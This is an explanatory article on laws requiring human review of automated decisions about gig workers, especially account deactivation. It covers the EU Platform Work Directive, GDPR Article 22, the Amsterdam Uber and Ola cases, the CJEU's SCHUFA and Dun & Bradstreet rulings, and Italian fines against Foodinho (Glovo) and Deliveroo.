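# Human Review of Automated Decisions About Workers, Including Platform Account Deactivation

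## How platforms block workers and what human review means

Digital labour platforms are companies that match customers with people who do paid tasks, such as driving, delivering food or cleaning, and organise the work largely through software. Examples include Uber, Deliveroo and Glovo. Workers get their jobs through an account in the company's app, so they lose that work and its income if the company closes the account. This is usually called deactivation. Software often flags the suspected problem that leads to a deactivation, and sometimes closes the account without human involvement.

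Lawmakers in several places have responded with rules about human involvement. Some require a person to make the original decision. Others give the worker a right to human review, in which a person with the power to change the decision reconsiders it. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually known as the Platform Work Directive, describes the grievance behind these rules, which is that people who work through platforms often do not know why a system decided against them and cannot discuss the decision with a person or contest it.

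### How many people work through platforms

Nobody knows precisely how many people work through apps. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, put the current number in the EU at 43 million, citing the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. But the Council's *Spotlight on digital platform workers in the EU* gives 28.3 million for 2022 and 43 million only as a projection for 2025. No later count supports that projection.

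Surveys with representative samples give much lower numbers. Eurofound, the EU's agency for research on living and working conditions, puts platform work at 2–5% of EU employment, about the size of temporary agency work. With roughly 200 million people employed in the EU, that is four to ten million. A 2022 pilot survey by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that about 3% of people aged 15 to 64 had done platform work in the previous twelve months. A single hour was enough to count, so a narrow definition can hardly explain the low result. In 2024 and 2025 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, surveyed all 27 member states and found a figure of 2.7%. Only about a fifth of those platform workers did it as their main job.

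The survey figures are probably more reliable than the 43 million figure, but according to the OECD, ordinary labour force and household surveys have not properly identified platform workers.

Worldwide figures are less reliable. Dragstra (2026), in *A Historic Milestone for Platform Workers Worldwide*, cites a World Bank estimate of between 154 and 435 million platform workers. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* gives that range for online gig work alone. The low end counts registered workers whom researchers traced through web scraping and website traffic, and the bank thinks it may be too low. A web survey in 17 countries produced much higher numbers. KSL's *Online gig work is growing rapidly, but workers lack job protections* explains that people can do online gig work largely at home, unlike work for Uber and other services tied to a place. The best-known global estimate therefore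 leaves out couriers and drivers, the workers at whom most deactivation laws are aimed. WIEGO's *What You Need to Know About the Gig Economy and Platform Workers*, which draws on the International Labour Organization (ILO), states that no accurate global figure exists. One reason is that most platforms do not publish how many active workers they have.

### From signal to block

A block starts with a signal, which is information that the platform treats as grounds for doubting the worker. Uber's *Understanding why drivers and delivery people can lose access to their accounts*, written for the United States, lists many signals. The most common are expired documents and failed identity checks.

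A driver whose licence or insurance certificate has lapsed can usually fix the problem by uploading a new one. Uber warns on its British page that checking a document may take 48 hours, and sometimes longer.

To check a worker's identity, the app requires a selfie on the spot and compares it with the profile picture. Platforms do this because some account holders rent out their accounts, and the European Labour Authority lists such identity fraud among the main challenges in policing undeclared platform work. But the real account holder can also fail the check because the light was poor or her appearance has changed since the profile picture was taken.

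Low ratings take longer to get a driver blocked. Uber sets a minimum average rating for each city, and a US driver's rating is the average of the last 500 that riders gave. One star instead of five therefore lowers the average by 0.008 points. This leaves time for a warning, which Uber says it gives to drivers who approach the limit. The company also excludes ratings from habitually negative riders. Uber (2023), in slides on the website of Minnesota's labour department, says it also excludes low ratings that come with complaints about price, traffic or a bad map.

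A customer complaint about dangerous driving, harassment or an order that never arrived can affect a worker immediately. Sometimes the company can check the complaint against other data. For example, after complaints about a driver, Uber may look at sensor readings from the driver's phone to see whether the person drives safely.

Fraud systems search for patterns that resemble cheating and produce a score or a flag. Uber's examples include several devices online at once, deliveries that take much longer than GPS estimates predict, and orders that a courier cancels after collecting the food. If a courier marks an order as delivered without delivering it, Uber treats it as suspected food theft. The same event can lead to both a complaint and a fraud flag, and both can be wrong. Some customers falsely report missing food to get a refund. Uber acknowledges this and says it has processes to detect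 it. In a Human Rights Watch survey in Texas, nearly half of the workers who reported a deactivation by an algorithm were later cleared.

The software may block the account as soon as a score or rating crosses a limit, or it may pass the case to an employee to decide. The platform may also block the account before any real inquiry. In its Minnesota slides, Uber told officials that drivers in fraud cases "may be suspended and then informed of their violation".

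There is a serious argument for blocking a worker before investigating a complaint. If a passenger reports that the driver was drunk, every further trip is a risk, and Uber points out that the law can require it to put the account on hold while it investigates. The argument is much weaker when a customer reports a missing meal.

A worker who objects to being blocked normally has to appeal to the company that blocked her. Uber has a Review Center in its app where workers can submit an explanation, a video or an audio recording, and says they can use it in most cases. The review generally doesn't cover failed background checks, because Uber classes them as a loss of eligibility. If the review succeeds, the company restores the worker's access, which is called reactivation.

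### Restriction, suspension and deactivation

Blocks differ in how much work they prevent and how long they last. Under the European Union's directive, a restriction is any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including a limit on which jobs she can get. For example, an Uber driver may still be able to deliver meals but no longer carry passengers. A suspension blocks the account temporarily, often while the company investigates a complaint, and deactivation closes the account.

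The legal meaning of "deactivation" varies by jurisdiction. In Australian law, the term also covers suspensions and some restrictions. Uber's *Maryland Driver Deactivation Policy*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses it more narrowly. Under this policy, losing access over a missing document, a failed background check or a failed facial recognition check is not a "deactivation" within the meaning of Maryland law, and the appeal procedure is for deactivations. Uber's Virginia policy has nearly the same list of exceptions but does not mention facial recognition, so a driver who fails that check could be treated differently in the two states. The label matters less for the worker's income, because a three-week suspension costs three weeks' earnings whatever the company finally decides.

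### Solely automated and supported decisions

A decision is solely automated if no human plays a meaningful part in it. It is a supported decision if a human makes it but relies on a system's score, flag or recommendation. The distinction matters because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, provides its right to human intervention only for solely automated decisions. The Platform Work Directive also covers supported decisions, since it applies to systems that "take or support" decisions.

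In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber nearly €825 million. The French privacy regulator, the CNIL, worked on the case. Its *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or deactivated them for low ratings. Uber told Reuters that it would appeal and that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations.

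Human involvement is hardest to assess when it falls between a fully automated decision and an investigation from scratch. If an employee sees two hundred fraud flags in a shift and confirms every one, a human has formally decided each case, but it is doubtful that she has played a meaningful part in any. Company promises can be just as unclear. Uber says on its US page that manual reviews "will always play a role", which could be true even if no person saw many of the decisions. On its page for Ireland, Uber makes the stronger promise that there "will always be a manual human review", but does not say how long the reviewer spends or what she looks at.

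### Four safeguards

People often use "human review" for any rule that involves a person somewhere in the process. At least four different protections are called human review or are closely related to it.

A human decision requirement applies before a platform blocks a worker. Under Article 10(5) of the directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. On its own, such a requirement gives the worker no information and no right to respond.

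A statement of reasons is a written account of why the company acted. The directive requires it no later than the day the decision takes effect. The statement lets a courier see what to dispute, for example if the company has confused her with someone else, but receiving it does not by itself require anyone to reconsider the decision.

Human review happens after a decision has been made or proposed, and usually only if the worker asks for it. The reviewer normally works for the platform. It counts as a review only if this person can reverse the outcome, so a support agent who can only read out the file does not provide one. Companies also limit who can ask. Uber's Irish page offers review for removals of more than seven days "outside of the most serious cases", so workers facing the most serious accusations may have the weakest claim to a review.

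In outside adjudication, a court, tribunal, regulator or other independent body decides the dispute. It is the only one of the four safeguards in which the decision-maker has no tie to the platform. But it tends to be slow and may cost money, which is an obstacle for a worker who has just lost her income.

A worker can easily have one of these without the rest. For example, an employee might look at a driver's file for a minute, close his account, and tell him only that he broke the terms of service. A human made the decision, but the driver has no usable reasons and nobody to ask for a review. In another case, software closes a driver's account on its own and sends her a full explanation with the GPS trace. A week later, an employee reconsiders the case and restores her access. She received reasons and a review, but no human made the decision to close her account. Whether either driver could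 have gone to a tribunal is a separate question.

The directive itself can split the safeguards in this way. Its rules on reasons and review do not apply to business users (roughly, self-employed people who offer services to consumers through an online intermediary), who must get those rights from a 2019 EU regulation instead. The requirement that a human make the decision has no exception for business users.

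### Why employment status matters

Employees can usually contest a dismissal. The European Pillar of Social Rights, a statement of principles that EU leaders proclaimed in 2017, provides that employees should receive reasons and reasonable notice beforehand, have access to impartial dispute resolution, and get redress if the dismissal was unjustified. National laws apply these principles differently. If a manager in an ordinary workplace relied on a faulty software score, the employee can at least challenge the dismissal itself, whatever part the software played.

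When a platform blocks a self-employed courier, the law treats it as one business ceasing to deal with another, not as a dismissal she can contest. Her rights are mostly those in a contract that the platform wrote. Maryland law improves drivers' position by making Uber's policy there enforceable as a term of their contracts. But Uber still wrote the policy, defines serious misconduct partly as whatever it "deems" dangerous or fraudulent, and decides the appeal.

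Most platform workers are in this position. According to the Council of the EU, 93% of the 28.3 million are self-employed, and platforms probably misclassify about five million of these, who should be employees. The total is doubtful for the reasons above, but the proportion gives some idea of how few can rely on dismissal law.

Lawmakers can try to have more workers classified as employees, so that existing protections cover them, or they can require safeguards for the decision itself, whatever the worker's status. The directive does both. Its preamble justifies the second approach on the grounds that automated systems affect the earnings of self-employed people in much the same way as those of employees.

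### The courier case

An invented example makes it easier to compare the laws. A courier has worked 20 paid hours a week through a delivery platform for eight months. A customer reports that an order never arrived, and the platform's fraud system flags the report. The platform blocks her account without warning on day 0, and she asks for a review on day 10.

These facts can matter because some laws protect only workers who have been on the platform for a minimum period or have done a minimum amount of work, and some set a deadline for objecting. Suspected fraud is also a common exception to notice requirements. The answer also depends on facts left open here: whether she is an employee or self-employed, whether anyone looked at the flag before the block, and whether the platform regards the block as a suspension or a deactivation. By the time she asks for a review, she has lost about 28 hours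 of paid work.

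## The Uber and Ola judgments in Amsterdam and the GDPR

The GDPR protects people whose personal data a company processes, whether they are employees or self-employed. Drivers for Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that then operated in Britain, used it to find out why software had blocked their accounts, cut their pay or given a particular ride to someone else. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies had Dutch subsidiaries that handled the drivers' data. Most of the drivers lived in Britain, which has since replaced Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions, in its own law.

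### When Article 22 applies

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that a computer makes alone. The EU Court of Justice reads this as a prohibition, so a company can violate it even if the worker never objects, although the wording suggests a right that someone has to invoke.

The article covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities explained that a company cannot avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the system produces. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The human involvement may not be merely symbolic, according to lecture slides on Zwenneblog (2022), the website of the Leiden law professor Gerrit-Jan Zwenne.

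The decision must also have a legal effect on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way. Terminating a contract has a legal effect. Refusing someone work may be serious enough even if it leaves her legal rights unchanged. Closing an account that a person depends on for income would meet this condition on almost any reading, but short suspensions are more contentious.

A company may let software decide alone under three exceptions: if this is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Platforms will usually invoke the contract exception. Consent must be free, and a courier who would lose her work by refusing can hardly give it freely. The GDPR's preamble mentions fraud monitoring as something a law might authorise, but the company needs such a law and cannot rely on its own terms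 of service.

A company that relies on contract or consent must give the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express her point of view and to contest the decision. If it relies on a law instead, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

Human review under Article 22 is a condition for lawful automation. If no exception applies, the decision is unlawful, and a later review does not make it lawful. If an employee really made the decision, Article 22 gives the worker no right to have it reviewed, even if the employee decided badly.

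The GDPR sets stricter rules for sensitive data, including biometric data used to identify someone. A company may fully automate a decision based on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. This could matter to a driver who loses access after a failed selfie check.

### The right to an explanation and the one-month limit

Under Article 15, anyone can ask a company for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. Under Article 15(1)(h), they can also ask whether the company makes automated decisions of the kind described in Article 22 and, "at least in those cases", receive meaningful information about the logic involved and the likely consequences.

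The rights to human review and to an explanation both depend on whether the decision was fully automated. The Amsterdam cases, which were largely about information, therefore turned into disputes over what Uber's employees had done.

Under Article 12(3), the company must tell the person what it has done about her request without undue delay, and within one month at the latest. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the company has received many requests, but it must tell her about the extension and the reasons for it within the first month. The same limit applies to requests for an explanation and for human intervention. These provisions do not require the company to unblock the account in the meantime.

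### The District Court's judgments of 2021

The Amsterdam District Court decided three cases brought by drivers in March 2021, two against Uber and one against Ola. The App Drivers & Couriers Union and Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain their data, supported the drivers.

In one of the Uber cases, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts and told them the reason was fraud. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the later appeal, the drivers lost significant income and had no personal contact with the company. Uber argued that software had only flagged the suspicious activity. It said that a specialist team in Kraków had then investigated, and that two of the team's employees had to agree before Uber closed an account.

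The District Court accepted this account. It held that because humans had made the decisions, Article 22 did not apply and Uber did not have to explain the logic of its system. The court accepted that software had imposed a temporary block without human involvement, but held that the block had no lasting effect and so was not significant enough for Article 22 to apply. This is hard to reconcile with the earnings that drivers lose during a suspension.

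Ola did worse than Uber. The court found that Ola's system made deductions from drivers' earnings without human involvement, and ordered the company to explain how the system made them. The legal scholars van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) write that this was the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the UK Human Rights Blog (2021) that to his knowledge no court had previously found workers to be subject to automated decisions under Article 22.

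A separate case from the same year looks like the drivers' greatest success, but it was a default judgment because Uber had not appeared in court. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports that the court found Uber's decisions to dismiss a group of drivers solely automated and invalid, and ordered Uber to take the drivers back. The judges never tested the company's evidence about human involvement, so the ruling carries little weight on that question.

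### What the Court of Appeal changed

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on all three March 2021 cases, largely in the drivers' favour. The deactivation appeal involved four drivers, three from Britain and one from Portugal.

The Court of Appeal did not accept that Uber's review team took the case outside Article 22. It found that the human reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", as quoted by Fountain Court Chambers, the London chambers of Jacob Turner, a barrister who assisted the drivers' lawyer. Uber had described a procedure but had not shown that its employees had any real influence on the outcome. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before closing their accounts, so the employees had only the data that had raised the suspicion and could not hear an innocent explanation.

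BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, an article by a Belgrade law firm, treats the ruling as guidance on what genuine human involvement requires. The ruling probably matters at least as much for who has to prove that involvement. In Dutch civil cases, the party that relies on a fact normally has to prove it, but the GDPR requires companies to show that they comply. Zwenneblog (2023) asks whether the court partly reversed the burden of proof. If it did, that would help drivers a great deal, because a driver in London cannot find out how long someone in Kraków looked at his file.

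The other two judgments applied Article 22 well beyond deactivation. Six British drivers had asked Uber about its ratings, upfront prices and "batched matching" system, which pairs drivers with passengers. The Ola drivers wanted to know about their "fraud probability score" and "earning profile", and how the company allocated rides. According to a news report that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, the court found that assigning rides, rating drivers, and calculating prices and fraud scores could all count as automated decisions.

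Both companies had to hand over much more information as a result. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the three judgments, Metikoš (2023) concludes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests. Eurofound notes that the court also rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding information needed to explain the decisions.

The deactivated drivers won an explanation, which is less than reinstatement. They had asked for information, and the court ordered Uber to provide it.

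### Whether the companies complied

On 5 October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the information the Court of Appeal had ordered. Eurofound puts the penalty at €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, a rate at which the initial sum corresponds to 146 days of delay. Though large for two explanations, the sum was small relative to Uber's revenue of more than $37 billion that year. Ekker, in a statement published by the drivers' union ADCU, called Uber's refusal "highly objectionable".

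The penalty ruling did not concern Ola, which closed its British business in 2024. It is unclear whether Ola's drivers ever received everything they had won.

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, found wider problems with Uber's handling of requests and fined it €10 million in December 2023 (*Besluit tot oplegging van een bestuurlijke boete aan Uber*, 2023). Uber had given drivers guidance notes on their data only in English, and had answered access requests in a form that was not easily accessible. A driver might have received every file he was entitled to and still been unable to work out why Uber had blocked him.

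The authority's much larger fine of August 2026 also casts doubt on the District Court's treatment of temporary blocks, because the fine covers suspensions too. If a court upholds the fine on appeal, platforms will struggle to argue that a suspension is too minor for Article 22 to apply.

In another case now before the Dutch courts, a collective action, the foundation WIE International claims that Uber breaks Article 22 by letting software set drivers' pay and allocate rides. The claim covers drivers in seven countries since December 2020. *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the foundation's summary of the claim, cites a preliminary estimate that the foundation commissioned from the consultancy Oxera. It found that 48% of the Dutch drivers in Oxera's data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. No court has ruled on these figures.

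### When a score counts as the decision

The Amsterdam judges had to consider how much Uber's employees contributed to its decisions. The EU Court of Justice faced a similar problem and asked how much the outcome already depended on a score before a human became involved.

The EU Court of Justice's ruling of 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21 concerned SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score, it gave her the number and a general outline of its method but withheld the rest as a trade secret. SCHUFA also argued that it did not make decisions, because it only supplied a score and the lender decided whether to lend.

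If the court had accepted this, the woman would have had nobody to ask how SCHUFA calculated the score. The lender would not have known, and could have said its own employee made the decision. SCHUFA had the information but would have had no duty to share it.

The court therefore held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The credit agency then needs one of the three exceptions and owes the person an explanation. In the SCHUFA case, the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumer loans almost every time.

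### What the company has to explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the court set out what such an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check rated her a poor risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, would not properly explain the rating.

The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data to reach its result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because an ordinary person could not use either to check the decision. The court suggested that a company might instead show how much the result would have changed if the person's data had been different.

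For a courier, this could mean learning that the system flagged her because her phone was 400 metres from the customer's address when she marked the order as delivered, and that it would not have flagged her at 50 metres. She could then point out that the customer had entered the wrong address, or that GPS is unreliable between tall buildings. If she were told only that the system considers "location data and order history", she would have nothing to dispute.

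A company can still object that disclosure would reveal trade secrets, but it cannot decide for itself that this objection prevails. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The weighing is harder for fraud detection than for credit scores, because a platform can plausibly argue that publishing its exact thresholds would teach people how to cheat. That is a reason to withhold some thresholds, but hardly the system's records about a particular courier on a particular evening.

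### Whether this covers supported decisions

The two rulings partly close the gap for decisions that humans make with automated support. If a platform's fraud system gives a courier a high score and an employee then closes her account, *SCHUFA* suggests that the score may itself be the decision, even though a human took the last step.

*SCHUFA* does not settle whether the same rule applies when one company both calculates the score and acts on it, and a platform could argue that it doesn't, because that case concerned two separate companies. But the court was worried that companies could avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision into a score and a formal approval, which is even easier to do within one company. It would also be strange if a platform were better off because it had built its own scoring system instead of buying scores.

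Proving that employees relied strongly on the score is a more serious problem. The court did not set a threshold. If employees confirm 98 of every 100 flags, they may be approving them blindly, or the flags may be accurate. A confirmation rate of 60% would suggest that employees exercise some judgment, but would not show that they did so in a particular case. Workers do not normally know the rate. The Court of Appeal helped workers by requiring Uber to prove its employees' influence, but courts in other countries do not have to follow a Dutch ruling.

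*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* does not solve the problem, because the right it defines applies only to automated decisions. A worker whose case received a careless but real human assessment gets neither the explanation nor the review. The Platform Work Directive largely avoids this difficulty because its scope is wider.

### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU rules on data and technology. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions. The new text would instead state that companies may make such decisions only under one of the three exceptions. It would also let companies use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

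The Commission argues that this would provide legal certainty. Humans can make almost any decision if they have enough time, so a company could hardly ever use the contract exception if "necessary" were read strictly. For example, an online lender that promises an answer within seconds would have to explain why it does not employ people to give the same answer in three days.

Critics say the proposal would weaken protection. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, argues that the Commission wants to abandon a general ban and make automated decisions easier.

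The change of form may matter less than these objections suggest, because "only where" still rules out everything outside the three exceptions. The change to the contract exception would probably affect platform workers more. Uber has told courts that a team of employees investigates suspected fraud. Under the present text, a driver can use this to argue that fully automated deactivation is unnecessary and therefore unlawful. Drivers would lose that argument under the new text. But a platform that openly relied on the exception would have to offer human review, which Article 22 does not require if the platform maintains that an employee made the decision.

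The member states have resisted part of the proposal. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed signs that the Council had dropped the new structure. The Council of the EU's April explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that its presidency wanted to preserve the prohibition and the "rights-based nature" of the article, but kept the Commission's point about contracts in the preamble. The draft that the Council of the EU (2026) discussed in May follows the same approach and retains the rights to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision.

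In a less prominent part of the package, the Commission wants to let companies refuse a person's request for her data, or charge for it, if she is abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting that data. Drivers have used such requests to gather evidence for disputes about their work, so a platform could try to present this as abuse. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study which concludes that the Omnibus would weaken workers' data rights. The Council's May draft is narrower and would let a company refuse on this ground only if it can demonstrate an abusive intention.

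None of this is law yet, and the existing Article 22 still applies. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks between the institutions can begin only after the European Parliament has agreed its own position (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Members of Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the privacy provisions, according to *Ranking*, published by the Austrian privacy organisation noyb. In December, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its negotiations because of divisions within its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party.

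### The courier case under the GDPR

The courier qualifies for protection whether she is an employee or self-employed. The GDPR does not require a minimum period of work, so her eight months on the platform make no difference. Her request for a review on day 10 is in time.

If the fraud system blocked the worker without anyone looking at the flag, the decision was solely automated. The platform might argue that a suspension is not significant enough for the GDPR's ban on such decisions to apply, as the District Court held in 2021. Her lost earnings and the Dutch authority's recent fine both count against that argument. If the ban applies, the block was unlawful unless an exception covers it. If the platform relies on the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, and can show that the block was necessary, she still has a right to have a person intervene, to give her side and to contest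 the block.

The platform has until about day 40 to tell her what it has done about her request, and by then she will have lost about 114 hours of work. If it extends the deadline by two months, she may wait until about day 101 and lose almost 290 hours. It would have to justify the extension, and a dispute over one missing order is not very complex.

A driver's position is weaker if an employee looked at the fraud flag before the platform blocked her account. She would have to argue that the employee's part was symbolic, or that the fraud score had in effect determined the outcome. If she fails, she has no right to a review under Article 22.

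She can still ask for her personal data under Article 15, which may be the most useful thing she can do. The GPS record of the delivery could show that she was at the customer's door. If the platform has recorded something false about her, she can also demand that it correct the error.

If the platform refuses, the worker can complain to the data protection authority for free, or go to court and claim compensation. Either may take a long time. In the Amsterdam cases, two years passed between the first judgment and the appeal, and six months later two of the drivers were still waiting for Uber's explanation.

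## The Italian decisions on Glovo and Deliveroo

Data protection authorities can open an inquiry without a worker's complaint and can inspect a company's software themselves. Italy's authority, the Garante Privacy, did this in the summer of 2019 at two food delivery companies, Deliveroo and Foodinho. Foodinho runs the Glovo app in Italy and then belonged entirely to GlovoApp23, the Spanish company that owns the app. The authority fined Deliveroo and Foodinho in 2021, and Foodinho again in 2024. The 2021 decisions mainly concerned scores, shifts and orders, while the 2024 decision dealt with blocked accounts.

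### Scores and shifts in 2021

Foodinho's riders booked their work in one-hour slots, and those with a higher "excellence score" could see the booking calendar earlier. In *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Foodinho s.r.l* (2021), the Garante Privacy described how software calculated the score. Work at busy times and "productivity" counted for 35% each, customers' ratings for 15%, completed orders for 10%, and ratings from restaurants and shops for 5%. Productivity depended partly on accepting an order within 30 seconds. Only negative ratings affected the score, so praise from other customers could not offset an unfair complaint.

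A second program, Jarvis, assigned orders within each slot based on the rider's GPS position and vehicle type, and the pick-up and delivery addresses. The authority found that both systems made solely automated decisions that significantly affected riders, because they determined how much work a rider could get.

Foodinho objected that people had set the parameters. The authority replied that the software still made the individual decisions. It accepted, with little discussion, that the decisions were necessary for the riders' contracts, so Foodinho could automate them. But the contract exception also required Foodinho to give riders safeguards, which it had not done.

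Foodinho said riders could already obtain human intervention and contest decisions through a chat in the app, by email or at a help desk. The authority found no evidence that these channels served that purpose, or that riders knew they could use them to challenge an automated decision. Almost every platform has customer support, so a requirement for human review would add very little if a general help chat satisfied it.

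The authority also found breaches of the GDPR's rules on transparency, data retention, security and risk assessment, and of an Italian law on monitoring workers remotely. Foodinho's system recorded a rider's position every 15 seconds during a delivery and kept the route map for ten months.

The authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million. The case concerned 18,684 registered riders, although fewer than 5,000 made a delivery in any one month. Foodinho had 60 days to introduce human intervention and a way to contest decisions, and to start checking its algorithms for errors and its rating system for discriminatory use. It had a further 90 days to finish the checks. The authority left the company to design the review procedure and did not say who should carry out a review, how quickly, or whether a rider could keep working in the meantime.

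Six weeks later the authority fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in *Ordinanza ingiunzione nei confronti di Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* (2021). The case involved about 8,000 riders, according to the law firm Hunton, and the authority also found that Deliveroo's app collected too much data about them. The law firm A&O Shearman reports that Deliveroo had not been open enough about the algorithms that assigned orders and managed shift bookings, and that it had to introduce regular checks on the accuracy of their results. *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l*, an entry in Enforcement Tracker's database of GDPR fines, lists among the breaches the same missing safeguards for automated decisions as in Foodinho's case.

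### The message to a rider who had died

On 1 October 2022 Sebastian Galassi had a fatal road accident in Florence while delivering for Glovo. Two days later his account received a message that Glovo had deactivated it because he had not complied with the terms and conditions. His family made the message public, and the authority opened a second inquiry into Foodinho.

According to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a person had closed the account. After reading about the accident, a manager told an employee to disable it "as for the others". Foodinho said this was to stop anyone else from using it. The system required a reason from a fixed list that did not include death, so the company recorded "other". The software then sent its standard message, as it did whenever an account's status changed.

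Foodinho called this a human error. The authority disagreed, because the company had set up the system to send the same text whatever the reason for the change. The authority also rejected the argument that the GDPR does not protect the dead, because Italian law lets relatives exercise some of a dead person's data rights and the problem also affected every rider.

The standard message presented the deactivation as final, although Foodinho restored accounts if it accepted a rider's explanation. The authority found that the message breached the GDPR's principles of fairness and accuracy, and the duty to build data protection into the design of a system. Foodinho could keep using standard messages, but it had to write different ones for different situations and explain in them how to get a block lifted.

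### How Foodinho blocked accounts

Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in 2022 and blocked 53,861. About 36,500 riders made at least one delivery that year, so there were roughly three blocks for every two active riders.

The software imposed these blocks automatically, for example when a rider was holding too much customer cash, had an expired document or had not done the compulsory training. Employees became involved only afterwards, checking the rider's documents before restoring access.

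Deactivation for suspected fraud followed a longer procedure. Foodinho suspended the account and emailed the rider, who had six days to reply. If he replied, the operations team considered his answer and restored or closed the account. If he did not, Foodinho emailed him again to say the account was closed. The courier in the invented case asks for a review on day 10, so she would have missed this deadline. However, Foodinho said it could also consider later requests for reactivation.

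This procedure formally gave riders a human review before the final decision, but the Garante Privacy found that Foodinho had not shown that its employees' checks had any real influence on the outcome. For some of the grounds for deactivation, the authority could not see what a person had left to decide. One such ground was booking two slots on different days in less than a second, which Foodinho treated as a sign that the rider was using a bot.

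A longer review can matter even when the evidence seems clear, because automated evidence can be wrong. During Foodinho's facial recognition check, a bug closed the app and the system recorded a failed attempt. Foodinho admitted that this could have led to unjustified blocks. It stopped using the check in July 2022 and had brought it back throughout Italy by September 2023.

Foodinho also submitted an expert report to show that employees reviewed deactivations. The experts counted 3,768 deactivations between March and late December 2022, or about 13 a day. The inspectors' figure for the whole year works out at more than 17 a day, and there were also almost 150 blocks a day. The authority found the report inconclusive. Even if a team of reviewers could handle 17 deactivations a day, that would not prove that anyone examined the cases properly.

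The inspectors also found that workers at outside call centres had deactivated many accounts, although Foodinho had said that these call centres only helped riders to register and gave them live support. Foodinho could not show that it had given the workers instructions for deactivating accounts. A worker without such instructions would be unlikely to meet the standard for reviewers in the EU guidelines of 2018.

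The excellence score was still in use, with different weights. In Florence, completed orders now counted for 45% and customers' ratings for 33%. Riders could object to their ratings but could not see which customer or order a rating came from. The authority considered it extremely difficult to contest a rating without this information.

### The second fine and what had changed

The authority fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024. Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* again lists the missing safeguards for automated decisions among the breaches. The case concerned the data of more than 35,000 riders, according to the trade publication ID Tech Wire.

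The University of Padova Human Rights Centre reports that Foodinho had to revise its deactivation messages and give riders a way to obtain human intervention. The authority also prohibited it from processing riders' biometric data and gave it 30 days to delete what it held. Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches* (2024) adds that the company had to prevent discriminatory use of customer ratings and comply with the law on remote monitoring. The orders on human intervention, ratings and monitoring repeat those of 2021, so Foodinho had still not done what the authority wanted more than three years after the first decision.

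Part of the delay came from the courts. Foodinho challenged the 2021 decision, and a court in Milan annulled it in April 2022. The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil cases, overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho then failed to resume the case in the lower court, which made the 2021 decision final. For the roughly 17 months between the two judgments, the company had no valid order to follow, although the GDPR still applied.

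In the second inquiry, Foodinho argued that the case belonged to the Spanish data protection authority because a Spanish company owned the platform. The Garante Privacy replied that Foodinho was responsible for the data of riders in Italy, as the Court of Cassation had accepted in the first case. Foodinho also argued that the new inquiry duplicated the first. The Garante pointed out that the new inquiry covered a later period and new subjects, including blocked and deactivated accounts.

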